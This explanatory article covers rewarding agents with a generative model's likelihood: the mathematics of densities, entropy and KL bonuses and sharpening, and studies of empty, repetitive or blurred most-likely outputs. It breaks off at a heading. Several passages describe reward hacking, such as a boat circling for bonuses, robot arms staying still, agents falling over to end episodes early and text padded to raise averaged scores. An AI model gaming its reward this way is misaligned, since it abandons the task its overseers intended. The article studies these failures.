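# Generative-model likelihood as a reward: what agents learn from it in video, language and imitation

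## What does it mean to reward an agent with a generative model's likelihood?

A likelihood reward trains an agent using the probability that a generative model assigns to something, usually the agent's own behaviour. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, and it replaces a reward that a person would otherwise write by hand. In the simplest version, behaviour scores higher the more it resembles the model's training data.

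### Policies, rewards and generative models

An agent observes a situation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, now usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. For a robot arm, the observation might be a camera image and the action a set of motor commands. For a language model in training, the observation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Some researchers instead count the whole reply as a single action.

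The reward is a number that scores what happened, such as 1 if the cup ends up on the shelf and 0 if it does not. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually discounted, and the value of a policy is its average return. Reinforcement learning runs the policy, identifies the attempts that did better than average, and adjusts the network to make the actions in those attempts more probable.

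That last step already contains a log-probability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an update rule in which each change to the network follows the gradient of log π(action | situation), where π is the policy, weighted by how far the attempt beat the average. This term appears whatever the reward is. A likelihood reward adds a second log-probability, which is the score itself and usually comes from a different model.

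A generative model is a network that learns the probability distribution of its data closely enough to produce new examples like them. The most common way to train one is maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that make the training examples as probable as possible on average (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). Many trained models can also compute the probability of an item that came from elsewhere, and this use, as a density model, is the one that matters for rewards. Generative adversarial networks, for example, can't be used this way because they learn to produce convincing images without defining a probability for them.

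### How a model scores a sequence

Language models are autoregressive: they produce a sequence one item at a time, each with a probability that depends on the items before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the sequence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

In an example with made-up probabilities, a model gives "The" a probability of 0.10 as an opening token, "kettle" 0.02 after "The", and "boiled" 0.25 after "The kettle". The natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to −2.30 − 3.91 − 1.39 = −7.60, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 2,000 for "The kettle boiled". If the last token is instead "sang", with a probability of 0.01, the total falls to −10.82. An agent rewarded with this score therefore gets 3.2 points more for writing "boiled" than for writing "sang".

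A token's log-probability is never positive, so adding tokens cannot raise a text's total log-likelihood. Many researchers therefore divide the total by the number of tokens. Yang and colleagues call the negative of this average "sequence surprisal", and warn that a low value shows only that the text is probable under the model, not that it is correct.

The same arithmetic works for video, with frames in place of words. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) introduced VIPER, a method that rewards an agent at each step with the log-probability of the next frame given the recent ones.

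Diffusion models, which now dominate video generation, have no such chain to add up. In training, a fixed process adds noise to a clean image x₀ step by step until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. The finished network could arrive at a given clean image through countless different series of noisier images x₁ to x_T, and the image's likelihood is the total over all of them. That total is out of reach for realistic images. Training therefore uses a lower bound, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) writes out in full:

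log p(x₀) ≥ the average of log [ p(x₀, …, x_T) / q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀) ]

Here q is the known noising process, and the average is over noisy series drawn from it. The gap between the two sides differs from image to image, so an agent rewarded with the bound can gain by reaching likelier images or by reaching images for which the gap is small, and one cannot tell from the reward alone which it did. Flow-based models, which Lu (2026) treats alongside diffusion in *Generative Models*, turn noise into data through an invertible map and allow an exact likelihood. Researchers can recast a trained diffusion model in that form, but they must then solve a differential equation for every item they score.

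### Probabilities and densities

Tokens come from a finite list, so a model can give each one a nonzero probability. The height of a robot's gripper is continuous, and the probability of any exact value is zero, as *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) points out. For such a quantity, a model gives a density, or probability per unit of length, which must be integrated over an interval to get a probability. Digital images have 256 possible values for each colour of a pixel, and *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025) recovers the probability of one value by integrating the density over a bin 1/256 wide.

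A probability density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the units. Suppose a model of expert movement describes the gripper's height by a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millimetre. At the centre, the density is about 0.4 per millimetre, with a logarithm of −0.9. In metres, the same density is about 399 per metre, with a logarithm of +6.0. If the log-density is the reward at every step and the agent can end the episode early, using millimetres favours finishing quickly, while using metres favours prolonging the episode.

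Changing the unit shifts every score by the same amount, but other changes of coordinates can reorder the scores. A density falls where new coordinates spread points apart and rises where they squeeze points together. For example, a three-dimensional bell curve has its highest density at the centre in ordinary coordinates, but its density there is zero when the same points are described by their distance from the centre and two angles. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use this rule to show that some reversible change of coordinates gives every point the same density, and that others reverse the ranking of chosen points. Even with a perfect density model, then, which situations count as normal depends on the coordinates. An engineer who chooses to score joint angles rather than gripper positions is therefore also choosing part of the reward.

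Fitting a continuous density to discrete data causes another problem. The model can put ever narrower spikes on the permitted values, which makes its likelihood grow without limit. The usual remedy, according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), is to add random noise to the data before training. Escontrela and colleagues avoid this problem by compressing each frame into a grid of discrete codes and scoring the codes.

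### Four rewards that a model can supply

Researchers have used at least four quantities from generative models as rewards. Their formulas look alike, but the agent controls a different part of the calculation in each.

| Reward | What the model scores | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of behaviour | The frames, movements or words that the agent produced | The thing being scored |
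| Certainty about what comes next | How narrow the model's predictions are, whatever then happens | The history from which the model predicts |
| Likelihood of a reference answer | A fixed correct answer from the data | The reasoning that comes before the answer |
| Verdict | The agent's behaviour, through the model's reply to a question about it | The evidence on which the model replies |

Rewarding likelihood is easy to confuse with rewarding certainty. If the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, an agent rewarded for likelihood gets −0.11 for taking the first and −2.30 for taking the second. Certainty is usually measured by the negative of the entropy, which is the average of those two scores weighted by their probabilities. An agent rewarded for certainty therefore gets −0.33 whichever continuation it takes, and can raise its reward only by steering into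 situations with a more predictable future. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, use a reward of this kind for robots. They observe that a video model trained on expert behaviour generates less varied continuations after expert-like frames than after random ones. Their model is a diffusion model, so they estimate the entropy through a bound.

A reference-answer reward scores an answer from the dataset rather than text the agent writes. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) have a language model write out its reasoning, then reward it with the log-probability of the known correct answer given that reasoning. Because the answer is fixed, the model can't raise its reward by making the answer blander or shorter.

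A verdict can be a score, a choice between two attempts, or the probability of a "yes". In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) show a vision-language model a video of a robot and the statement that the video completes a certain task, then use the log-probability of the word "True" as the reward. This has the same form as a reference-answer reward whose answer is always "True", because both are the log-probability of a fixed text in a context that the agent influences. But it reflects the model's verdict on the task rather than the probability of the video. A video of a robot doing something odd may be very improbable and still make "True" a likely reply.

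The table covers the case where the scoring model stays fixed while the agent learns. In work on language, the scorer often changes too, because the policy scores its own output. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, which rewards a reply with its log-probability under the network that wrote it. Training can then raise the reward by changing the scorer. For example, a network that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time has an average reward of −0.67. Training it to answer A 99% of the time raises the average to −0.06, whether or not A is correct. Yang and colleagues explain that a self-scored reward is informative only if the network already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness.

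### Why not write the reward by hand?

A hand-written reward has to express what someone wants as a formula over quantities a computer can measure. For a robot stacking cups, this might mean tracking the exact position of every cup, which is available in a simulator but not to a real robot. Rewarding only the finished stack is much easier, but then the agent learns almost nothing until it succeeds by luck. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls reward functions notoriously difficult to engineer by hand in complex physical settings.

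Reward formulas can also reward the wrong behavior. Skalse and colleagues cite an agent in a boat-racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. In language, a program can check a sum or run code, but no simple program can evaluate a long proof in prose or a short story. Human judges can, but they become slower and more expensive as the outputs get longer.

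Text and recordings of people and machines doing things, by contrast, are abundant. A generative model can learn from them without anyone labelling what was good, and the same model can then score attempts at many tasks. Another advantage for reasoning in language is that reference answers often exist where automatic checkers do not, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues note of long-form questions.

A model trained on everything on the internet gives high probability to whatever is common there, skilled or not, which weakens the argument from abundance. Escontrela and colleagues trained on expert videos made for the purpose, many of them recorded from agents that had learned from hand-written rewards. They list the scarcity of such footage in the real world as a limitation of their method.

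### Conservative and exploitable

An agent is conservative if it stays close to behaviour that is common in the model's training data, even when rarer behaviour would be better. For example, a conservative robot might always lift cups one at a time by the handle, as in the training videos, even when scooping up three at once would be quicker.

Exploitability concerns how the reward relates to what it was meant to measure. Skalse and colleagues formalize this by calling a pair of reward functions, the true goal and its stand-in, "hackable" if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen under the stand-in (1 to 0), but lower under the true goal (1 to 2).

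This test is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when it covers every possible policy, including those that act at random, a stand-in reward passes only if it ranks policies exactly as the true goal does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Virtually all likelihood rewards therefore fail, as do nearly all other rewards in use. A more useful definition is that a reward is exploitable if training can find behaviours that earn high reward but have low value, and an agent trained on such a reward is exploitable in the same sense.

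People sometimes treat the two as opposite dangers, as if an agent that keeps close to its data must be safe from perverse solutions. The boat was exploiting its reward without being conservative, and the cup-lifting robot is conservative without exploiting anything. But the two can also coincide. Suppose a video model of a working robot arm gives each frame a log-probability of −1 if the arm has not moved since the last frame and −3 if it has, because demonstrations contain many pauses and a pause is easy to predict. A demonstration of 100 frames with movement in 40 of them scores −180. An arm that never moves scores −100 and accomplishes nothing. Each of its steps is among the most common in the data, which makes it conservative, and the high score for no work makes the reward exploitable. (No demonstration consists of 100 motionless frames, so the behaviour is common only one step at a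 time.)

Escontrela and colleagues ran into this problem on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their video model gave high likelihood to motionless sequences, and the agents they trained with it rarely moved. They suspected that neighbouring frames were too alike, partly because the arms in the demonstrations start slowly. They got better results by keeping only every fourth frame.

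## What behaviour maximises a likelihood reward?

Like the robot arms that learned to stay still, an agent that maximises only likelihood ends up repeating the single most probable behaviour it can reach, even if that behaviour hardly ever occurs in the data. A bonus for variety changes this, but its effect depends on its size and on what has to vary.

### From the mode to the whole distribution

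Let x stand for one complete episode, such as all the frames of a video or all the tokens of a text. The generative model gives it probability p(x). The agent, whose policy involves some chance, produces it with probability q(x). The agent's average reward is then

E_q[log p(x)] = Σ q(x) log p(x)

with the sum running over every possible episode. This is a weighted average of scores in which the agent picks the weights, and no average can exceed its highest member. Moving weight from a lower-scoring episode to a higher-scoring one always raises the total, so the best the agent can do is put all its weight on the mode.

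Suppose a model is trained on footage of people going up one floor and learns that 60% take the stairs, 30% the ramp and 10% the lift. The log-probabilities of these choices are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. An agent that copies the 60/30/10 split gets an average reward of −0.90, while one that always takes the stairs gets −0.51.

The remedy is to add the entropy of the agent's behaviour, H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x), which is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and grows with variety. The two terms combine neatly:

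E_q[log p(x)] + H(q) = −Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] = −KL(q || p)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is q = p. The agent that copies the crowd now scores −0.90 + 0.90 = 0, and the one that always takes the stairs still scores −0.51. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020) build an imitation method on this identity in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, and Escontrela and colleagues use it to justify adding an exploration bonus to their video reward.

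Rearranging the identity shows what happens without the bonus: E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q || p) − H(q). *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training diffusion models, points out that plain reward maximisation therefore pushes entropy down as well as divergence. When the two conflict, entropy can win. Switching from copying the crowd to always taking the stairs raises the divergence from 0 to 0.51, but it cuts the entropy from 0.90 to 0, so the reward goes up. (Ordinary training on fixed data averages log q over p instead, and that has its optimum at q = p with no bonus at all.)

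The bonus can also have a weight b other than 1. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one episode to another must gain nothing, so the marginal gain, log p(x) − b log q(x) − b, must be the same for every episode the agent could produce. Solving for q gives

q(x) = p(x)^(1/b) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. A weight below 1 exaggerates the differences between probabilities and a weight above 1 flattens them. As b approaches zero, the agent goes back to the mode.

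### A thousand coin tosses

With three routes, the mode is something people often do, but with long sequences it usually isn't. Escontrela and colleagues explain why with a weighted coin. Suppose an agent lays 1,000 coins in a row, choosing which way up each one goes, and is scored by a model that has learned from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A row of all heads scores 1,000 × log 0.6 = −510.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A particular row with 600 heads and 400 tails scores 600 × log 0.6 + 400 × log 0.4 = −673.0 nats. The all-heads row is therefore about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any single row with 600 heads.

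Nobody who tosses the coin 1,000 times will see the all-heads row, though, because its probability is about 10⁻²²². There is only one such row, against roughly 5 × 10²⁹⁰ rows with exactly 600 heads. About 95% of the time the number of heads falls between 570 and 630, giving scores between −685 and −661. Rows like these form the typical set. A score of −510.8 is far above that range, which is as strong a sign that the row did not come from the coin as a very low score would be.

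Since the tosses are independent, the formula for the optimum applies to each toss separately. At b = 0.5, for example, heads has a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and tails has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so the agent chooses heads 0.36/0.52 = 69% of the time.

| Weight b on entropy | Heads per toss | Average score | Chance of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −673.0 | about 10⁻²²² |
| 0.5 | 69% | −635.6 | about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |
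| 0.1 | 98% | −517.7 | 1 in 30 million |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | −510.9 | 74% |
| 0 (no bonus) | 100% | −510.8 | 100% |

At b = 0.1 the agent's rows look nothing like the coin's. They still vary, with about 17 tails in each, so a check for exact repetition would not detect a problem. Halving b again makes the agent produce the same row three times out of four.

### A reference model and a KL penalty

When researchers train language models, they more often use a KL penalty than an entropy bonus. The agent maximises E_q[log p(x)] − b KL(q || r), where r is a reference model, typically the network as it was before training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for any reward R with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for optimising under a constraint, here that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is r(x) exp(R(x)/b), rescaled. Setting R = log p gives

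q(x) ∝ r(x) p(x)^(1/b)

An episode must now be plausible under both models, and the agent never produces one that has zero probability under r, however likely it is under p. For example, if p gives heads a probability of 60%, r gives it 30% and b = 1, then heads gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and tails 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the agent chooses heads 39% of the time. If r gives every episode the same probability, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a constant.

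Often the network's own starting version serves as both the reward model and the reference model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyses this objective, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives its optimum as p(x) raised to the power 1 + 1/b. This exponent, usually written α, is always greater than 1, so the result is a sharpened version of the original model. For the coin, the share of heads is 69% at b = 1, 77% at b = 0.5 and 99% at b = 0.1. An entropy bonus of weight 1 brought the agent back to 60%, but no finite KL penalty does so here, because the penalty alone has its optimum at p and the reward shifts that optimum towards outcomes that are probable under p.

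Sharpening, like self-scored rewards, works only if confidence correlates with correctness. Tomihari and Sato show that as α increases, the average true value of the answers changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and log-probability, measured under the sharpened distribution. This covariance can change sign as α increases. Suppose a model gives 40% probability to a popular wrong answer, 35% to the correct one, and 1% to each of 25 other wrong answers. Raising α from 1 to 2 lifts the correct answer from 35% to 43%, mainly because the 25 rare answers lose nearly all their probability. At α = 10 the correct answer is down to 21%, because once the rare answers have almost no probability left, further sharpening moves probability from the correct answer to the popular wrong one.

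Tomihari and Sato approximated sharpening at α = 4 with a sampling procedure, without training. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, from 51% to 71% on 500 competition problems. When they ran the same procedure on a network with random weights, its average log-probability per token also rose, from −13.4 to −12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

### Variety of outcomes, not of actions

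The entropy in the identity is that of x, which the model scores. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead add the entropy of the agent's actions, because the policy network gives the action probabilities directly. The two entropies are equal for a language model writing text, since every token is both an action and part of x, but they can differ greatly for a robot.

For example, a robot might have ten buttons, one that opens a door and nine that do nothing. If its scoring model learned from recordings in which the door opens half the time, both outcomes have a log-likelihood of −0.69, so only the entropy bonus affects which buttons the robot presses. A bonus for varied outcomes makes it open the door half the time, as in the recordings. A bonus for varied actions makes it press all ten buttons equally often, so the door opens 10% of the time. In general, an action bonus of weight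 1 makes each outcome's probability proportional to its probability in the recordings multiplied by the number of ways to bring it about, which favours outcomes that are easy to reach by accident.

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the target each method implicitly matches. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the standard approach that adds a bonus for varied actions, includes the environment's dynamics in its target. This cancels the term that would otherwise reward varied observations, so the agent explores only in action space.

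Using the right entropy is harder because it requires the probability that the agent reaches each state. That probability depends on the environment, for which there is usually no formula. Kim and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound on the entropy. They also measure entropy over state-action pairs pooled across time, rather than over whole trajectories, so an agent can match how often each pair occurs without matching the order.

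### When the agent cannot reach the target

So far we have assumed that the agent can produce any distribution over episodes. A wheeled robot, for example, can't take the stairs, however common they are in the footage. If it can produce any distribution over the remaining episodes, the optimum with a full entropy bonus is p restricted to those episodes and rescaled, which gives 75% ramp and 25% lift. Without the bonus, the robot always takes the ramp. If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the entropy is zero for every such policy, so even with the bonus the best policy produces the most probable reachable episode.

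Rescaling becomes risky when every episode the agent can produce is improbable. If a robot's arm never appears in the training footage, the model might assign probability 10⁻³⁰ to the robot's best episode and 10⁻³³ to another. At b = 1, the robot will prefer the first by a thousand to one. The training data contained nothing like either episode, so this preference depends entirely on how the model's estimates happen to behave far from that data.

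The policy network can also limit the agent's behaviour. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the policy can only express its steering as a single bell curve. If the curve matches one side, KL(q || p) is log 2 = 0.69. A curve wide enough to cover both sides would have a much higher divergence, because it would put much of its probability on the obstacle, where p is almost zero. The agent therefore picks a side, even with the full entropy bonus. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) explains that KL(q || p) and KL(p || q) have the same optimum when q is unrestricted but not when it is restricted, and that minimising KL(p || q) tends to place a restricted q between the peaks, which here means driving at the obstacle.

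Mode-seeking of this sort tends to happen but is not guaranteed. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a single bell curve fitted to a mixture of two by minimising KL(q || p) could spread over both. It proposes splitting the divergence into its two parts and deliberately reducing the weight on entropy, which is the b above.

### The pull towards predictable situations

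Randomness in the environment introduces another bias. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms and then stays there for 50 steps. One room has a television that shows one of eight pictures at random at each step, and the other is quiet and never changes. In the training videos, 90% of people choose the room with the television. The scoring model has learned all of these probabilities, so it predicts each room as accurately as possible.

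In the television room, every frame has probability 1/8 and scores −2.08. Over 50 steps this totals −104.0, and the choice of door adds −0.1. The quiet room scores −2.3 for the unusual choice of door and 0 for every step after that. The agent therefore goes to the quiet room every time, although only one person in ten chose it. A bonus of weight 1 for varied actions adds at most log 2 = 0.69 here, far less than the difference of 102 between the two rooms' scores.

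The agent does nothing unusual in the television room, but it loses reward for randomness it didn't cause, because even a perfect model must spread its probability over eight pictures. When the next frame is random and the model predicts its probabilities correctly, the likelihood reward is on average a reward for certainty. An entropy bonus over whole trajectories removes this bias, because it adds back the 104.0 lost to the television's randomness. Only the choice of door then matters, and the optimum is again to choose the television 90% of the time. Escontrela and colleagues list the preference for low-uncertainty states as a limitation of their method when the environment or the demonstrator is noisy.

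Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned this bias into a goal. Their agent's reward is the log-probability of its current state under a density model that they refit after every step to the states of the episode so far. This rewards the agent for reaching states similar to those it has already visited, and it requires no expert data. In environments that become disordered when left alone, agents learned to play Tetris, dodge fireballs in the video game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling, all without a task reward. In one maze, agents could escape their pursuers by going through doors whose positions changed in each episode, accepting more surprise early on for a safe room later. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static environment the agent may find a trivial solution, because doing nothing is already predictable there.

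Sharpened language models have a similar bias. Suppose a model begins an answer with A 40% of the time and with B 60% of the time. A has only one possible continuation and B has four equally probable ones, so the complete answers have probabilities of 40% for A and 15% for each version of B. Squaring these (α = 2) gives 0.16 for A and a total of 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09 for B, which raises A's share to 64%. Squaring the probabilities one token at a time, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does, instead lowers A's share to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 31%.

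Tomihari and Sato prove that the gap between the two methods depends only on how spread out the continuations are, which they measure with a quantity related to ordinary entropy. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the methods agree if the constant that rescales each step's probabilities never depends on what came before, which is why the coin could be treated one toss at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes preferring a few strong continuations over many weak ones as valuable in reasoning, where an early mistake can leave a model struggling. That is plausible when the continuations are spread out because the model is confused. But the four B answers might equally be four wordings of one correct solution, in which case B loses because there are several good ways to write it.

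### Sums, averages and stopping early

Extra steps never raise a summed log-probability of discrete items, so an agent can gain by ending the episode early. For example, a robot that finishes its task in 50 steps scoring −0.2 each gets a total of −10. If it instead falls over after 5 steps scoring −1.5 each, and the fall ends the episode, it gets −7.5. Falling earns the higher reward, even though the model assigns a lower probability to each step.

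This problem is well known in adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a network trained to tell expert behaviour from the agent's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias, and calls the opposite effect, caused by always-positive rewards, survival bias. Adding a constant to the reward at every step, as the switch from millimetres to metres did for the gripper, can turn one bias into the other. If 1 is added to each step of the robot's reward, finishing earns 40 and falling earns −2.5, but wandering about for 1,000 steps at 0.8 each earns 800. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) reports that positive rewards suit tasks where the aim is to survive, and that penalties suit tasks with a goal to reach, unless the agent can also end the episode by dying.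 Adding a constant makes no difference if episodes are always the same length.

A text ends when the model produces a special stop token, which has a probability of its own. Stopping too soon may be very improbable, but the agent pays for that once, whereas it pays for a longer answer at every token. The usual division by the number of tokens removes this advantage and creates another. Consider a useful answer of 20 tokens scoring −1.5 each, an attempt that breaks off after 2 tokens scoring −3 each, and the useful answer followed by 180 tokens of repetition at −0.02 each:

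| Text | Tokens | Summed score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks off at once | 2 | −6.0 | −3.00 |
| Useful answer | 20 | −30.0 | −1.50 |
| Useful answer plus repetition | 200 | −33.6 | −0.17 |

The sum favours breaking off and the average favours the padding. The useful answer on its own wins under neither.

A full entropy bonus removes the bias towards short texts. There are so many more long texts than short ones that, at the optimum, long texts together regain the share of probability they have under the model. Sharpening brings the bias back. Suppose a model generates 5-token texts half the time and 50-token texts the other half, with two equally probable choices at each token. At α = 4, the short texts as a group become 2¹³⁵, or about 4 × 10⁴⁰, times as probable as the long ones.

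Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, saw this happen when they fine-tuned models in stages towards the sharpened distribution, up to α = 4, using the summed log-probability. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, collapsed into very short answers, and they report no accuracy for it. The instruction-tuned version did not collapse, and its accuracy on the 500 competition problems rose from 73% to 78%. Talwar and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, which gives a model a stronger tendency to write answers of appropriate length. Sampling methods that aim at the same distribution with less compute had avoided the collapse only because they never got close to that distribution.

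Talwar and colleagues also compared sums with averages in a simpler setting, where they drew several answers from the base model and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing by the average gave 67% accuracy, and choosing by the sum gave 63%. Padding had little chance to affect this result, because the base model had not been rewarded for padding its answers. Training on the average would reward padding whenever it appeared and make it more frequent.

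## Why is the most likely output often empty, repetitive or plain?

An agent that maximises likelihood tends towards the outputs its scoring model rates highest, so it helps to know what those are before training it. Several groups have searched trained models for their most likely outputs, and found empty strings and repeating text from language models, and blank, blurred or cartoon-like pictures from image models.

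### Empty translations and looping stories

The single most likely text can be found without scoring every possible text, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Extending a text can only lower its total log-probability, so a search can drop any beginning that already scores below the best complete text found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this to find the exact most likely German translation of 2,169 English sentences under a neural translation model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most likely translation was the empty string. The exact translations scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search, the usual method, keeps only a few promising beginnings at each step (ten in this case). It scored 30.3, even though it missed the most likely translation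 for 57.7% of the sentences.

The most likely translation was empty more often for long sentences, and almost always for those above 40 tokens. But the most likely translations were fine when Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation. Exact search then scored 37.9 on the sentences they could still search, slightly above beam search at 37.0.

In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents. When they always took the most probable next token (greedy decoding), 73.7% of the passages ended in a loop, against 0.3% of human texts. The greedy text was also far more probable, with a geometric mean of 0.67 per token compared with 0.08 for human text. Each time a phrase recurs, the model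 gives a higher probability to repeating it again, so after a few repeats, another one lowers the passage's probability by almost nothing. With beam search at a width of 64 or more, the model stopped straight after the prompt, much as the translation model did.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to rate 100 sentences spread across a wide range of likelihoods under a GPT-2 model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For one prompt about a football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that soon went back to copying the prompt had −14. Fewer than 0.5% of random samples scored above the turning point, so someone using the model normally would rarely see the problem, but training an agent on the score pushes it towards those outputs.

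### Newer language models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search to find the most likely replies of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and of Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. The most likely reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts under LLaMA, 16% under Alpaca and 7.7% under Guanaco. When LLaMA's most likely reply wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer.

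According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), the leading chat models largely no longer need a penalty on repeated text, even under greedy decoding, but models that write out long reasoning still get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same long stretch of text appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, where sampling is close to greedy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Developers therefore advise users to sample at temperatures of about 0.6 to 1, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes.

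More recent ratings are also evidence against searching for likely text. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), human raters gave text from beam search an average of 2.00 out of 5, the lowest of the methods compared, and gave human text 3.26. Very low likelihood is still a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested log-probability as a filter for wrong answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. Raising the minimum log-probability helped up to about −2.5 and made little difference beyond that, so the paper recommends setting a minimum likelihood rather than maximising it.

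Checking for variety as well as likelihood doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Researchers often score language models by the probability another model assigns to their output, and add a check on how varied the words are. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that ungrammatical word lists and periodic loops, produced without any training, match or beat trained diffusion language models on both measures. The check measures variety of words within a text, whereas the entropy bonus that makes an agent match the model's distribution rewards variety among whole texts.

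### Flat colours, blurred faces and cartoons

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow-based model with an exact likelihood, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They used bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of colour values, so a lower score means a more likely image. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the log-density of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image on average, even though they were unlike anything in the training data.

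Two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, gave the same ordering. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on the house numbers, those images still scored higher than the photographs. Images of one flat colour scored best, at 0.589.

Models also tend to assign higher density to plainer images within a single dataset. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by their density under several models and compared the rankings with how much each image shrinks under JPEG compression. The correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model.

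In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. They generated an image in the normal way down to a chosen noise level, then finished it without the random noise that the usual sampler adds at each step. On CIFAR-10, the result was more likely than all 512 ordinary completions they compared it with at each noise level. They also tried larger models of faces, churches and everyday objects. Leaving out the noise from an early stage gave blank images, leaving it out from a middle stage gave cartoon drawings even though the training data contained no cartoons, and leaving it out from a late stage gave blurry pictures.

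Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and likelihood had a correlation of 0.97 with how little information the image file contained. The photographs were blurred to seven different strengths, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 on unaltered photographs, which is a better guide to ordinary images.

Two recent models of ImageNet64, a collection of small photographs of varied objects, differ on which images are most probable. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), the most probable images show single objects on plain backgrounds and the least probable are densely textured. In *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026), sharper images get high probability and blurrier ones low. Both models estimate the density of the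 same kind of data, so if the images in the two papers are representative, at least one model is badly wrong about which images are most and least probable.

### A perfect model can have a bad mode

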